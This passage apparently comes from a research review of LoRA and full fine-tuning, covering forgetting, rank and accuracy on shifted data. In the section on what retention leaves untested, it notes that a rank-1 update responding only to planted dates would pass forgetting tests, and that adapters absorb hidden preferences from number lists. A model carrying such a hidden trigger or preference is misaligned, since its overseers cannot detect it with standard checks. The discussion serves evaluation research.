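
λ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²

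to the training loss. W₀ is the pretrained matrix, W is the current one, and the columns of U and V are the k strongest output and input directions. The penalty applies only to changes in how the strong inputs affect the strong outputs. By default, k is 768 and λ is 1.

The experiments trained three models on worked mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests and on six tests of science, instruction following, general knowledge and safety.

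| Model | Maths: before | Full fine-tuning | With the penalty | Other tests: before | Full fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 25.7 | 26.0 | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.7 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 47.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 |

The penalty improved every average slightly. On the smallest model, it recovered about a quarter of what full fine-tuning had lost on the other tests. On Llama, there was nothing to recover because mathematics training raised the other scores. The paper calls the other tests out-of-domain, but they mostly measure abilities the model already had, so they don't show whether it solved the mathematics problems more robustly.

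Retention can be a misleading goal. One baseline, which gives more weight to training tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, preserved other abilities partly because the model learned little from the training. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 53.7 on the other tests, slightly better than the penalty, but its mathematics score fell to 35.8, below the original model's.

Despite its success, the penalty may not prevent LoRA's intruders. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a random direction has about 19% of its squared length inside a 768-dimensional subspace, so the penalty would act on only about 3.5% of the squared strength of a new link between random input and output directions. Intruders are not random, but by definition they differ from each pretrained direction. Forgetting may come from new strong directions under LoRA and from changes to the old ones under full fine-tuning. *Rotation-Preserving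 Supervised Fine-Tuning* gives a LoRA version of its penalty but doesn't test it.

### Rank and accuracy on shifted data

Some recent studies vary the rank and test on shifted data, which addresses the question more directly than testing old skills. *MS-MFAD* (2026) fine-tuned a model to detect face spoofing, such as deepfakes, and measured the share of attacks it accepted as real. On data like its training data, this error stayed low at every rank. On a dataset from a different source, the error rose from rank 8 to rank 32 and fell slightly at rank 64. Rank 8 did best, though its error was still high.

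The paper suggests that models fine-tuned at higher ranks learned features specific to the training source, as the protective view predicts. But it identified no such feature, and the slight improvement at rank 64 doesn't fit a steady trend. Its measure also counts only missed attacks, so a model that became more likely to label any face fake would score better without getting better at telling real faces from fake ones.

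*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) trained adapters of four ranks on 7 million question-and-answer examples. The out-of-distribution score was 41.5 at ranks 16 and 32, 41.4 at rank 64 and 38.9 at rank 128. The in-distribution score varied less, between 42.1 and 43.2, and was also lowest at rank 128. The out-of-distribution drop may reflect forgetting as well as poorer use of the new training, because a specialist model's score there can depend on knowledge it had before fine-tuning.

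The same study compared standard LoRA at rank 64 with RsLoRA, which divides α by the square root of the rank rather than by the rank itself, making the update larger for the same α. Standard LoRA gave a much more balanced model. Both used the same rank, so a difference in performance between two high-rank adapters could also come from the size of the update.

Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *How Much is Too Much?*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on question answering inside and outside the training domain. LoRA was competitive overall and sometimes better at particular ranks, especially on reasoning tasks. This is some support for LoRA, but it doesn't show that a lower rank is always safer. In the earlier comparison on RoBERTa-base, rank-8 LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on altered test examples, even though it did slightly better on ordinary ones.

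The chosen rank may also be a poor measure of how restricted an update is. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* (Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping) reports that LoRA updates often leave much of the allowed rank unused. Raising the rank from 64 to 128 may therefore change the learning rate's effect or the size of the update more than the number of directions the update uses. These studies don't support a general rule about rank and out-of-distribution accuracy, but they are a reason to test more than one rank on shifted data.

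### What retention leaves untested

A model can keep all its old abilities and still rely on a cue for a new task. A rank-1 update that responds only to planted dates has no effect on text without them, so the model's scores on common sense and school science stay the same. This update would get a nearly perfect score on a test of forgetting. An update that taught the model to judge film reviews by their content would have to change how the model responds to ordinary words, which might cause more forgetting.

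A model can also forget old skills and still avoid a shortcut. For example, it might lose its ability to write code while learning to judge reviews by their content. Preserving pretrained features also preserves the ones that detect shortcut cues. Models trained with low-rank adapters can pick up hidden preferences from lists of numbers more readily than fully fine-tuned models.

Forgetting is still useful evidence about some causes of poor generalisation. If full fine-tuning damages features that a task needs on unfamiliar data, a method that prevents the damage should help, as the two-step method did in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. But showing that it helps requires a test on that task. The table shows what each study compared and measured.

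| Study | Methods compared | Trained task on shifted data | Old abilities | Reliance on a known cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Linear probing, full fine-tuning | Yes | No | No |
| Trivedi and colleagues | Linear probing, full fine-tuning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Biderman and colleagues | LoRA, full fine-tuning | No | Yes | No |
| Shuttleworth and colleagues | LoRA, full fine-tuning | No | Yes | No |
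| *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* | Full fine-tuning with and without a penalty | No | Yes | No |
| *MS-MFAD* | LoRA at several ranks | Yes | No | No |

The one study in the table that measured reliance on a known cue didn't use LoRA, but its images with digits would suit a direct comparison. Researchers could train models with LoRA at several ranks, linear probing and full fine-tuning, tuning the learning rate separately for each, and test every model with matching and random digits. They could also measure how much each model had forgotten about its original task. If preservation explains the protection, the models that forget least should lose the least accuracy when the digits become random, even among models that learned the photographs equally well.
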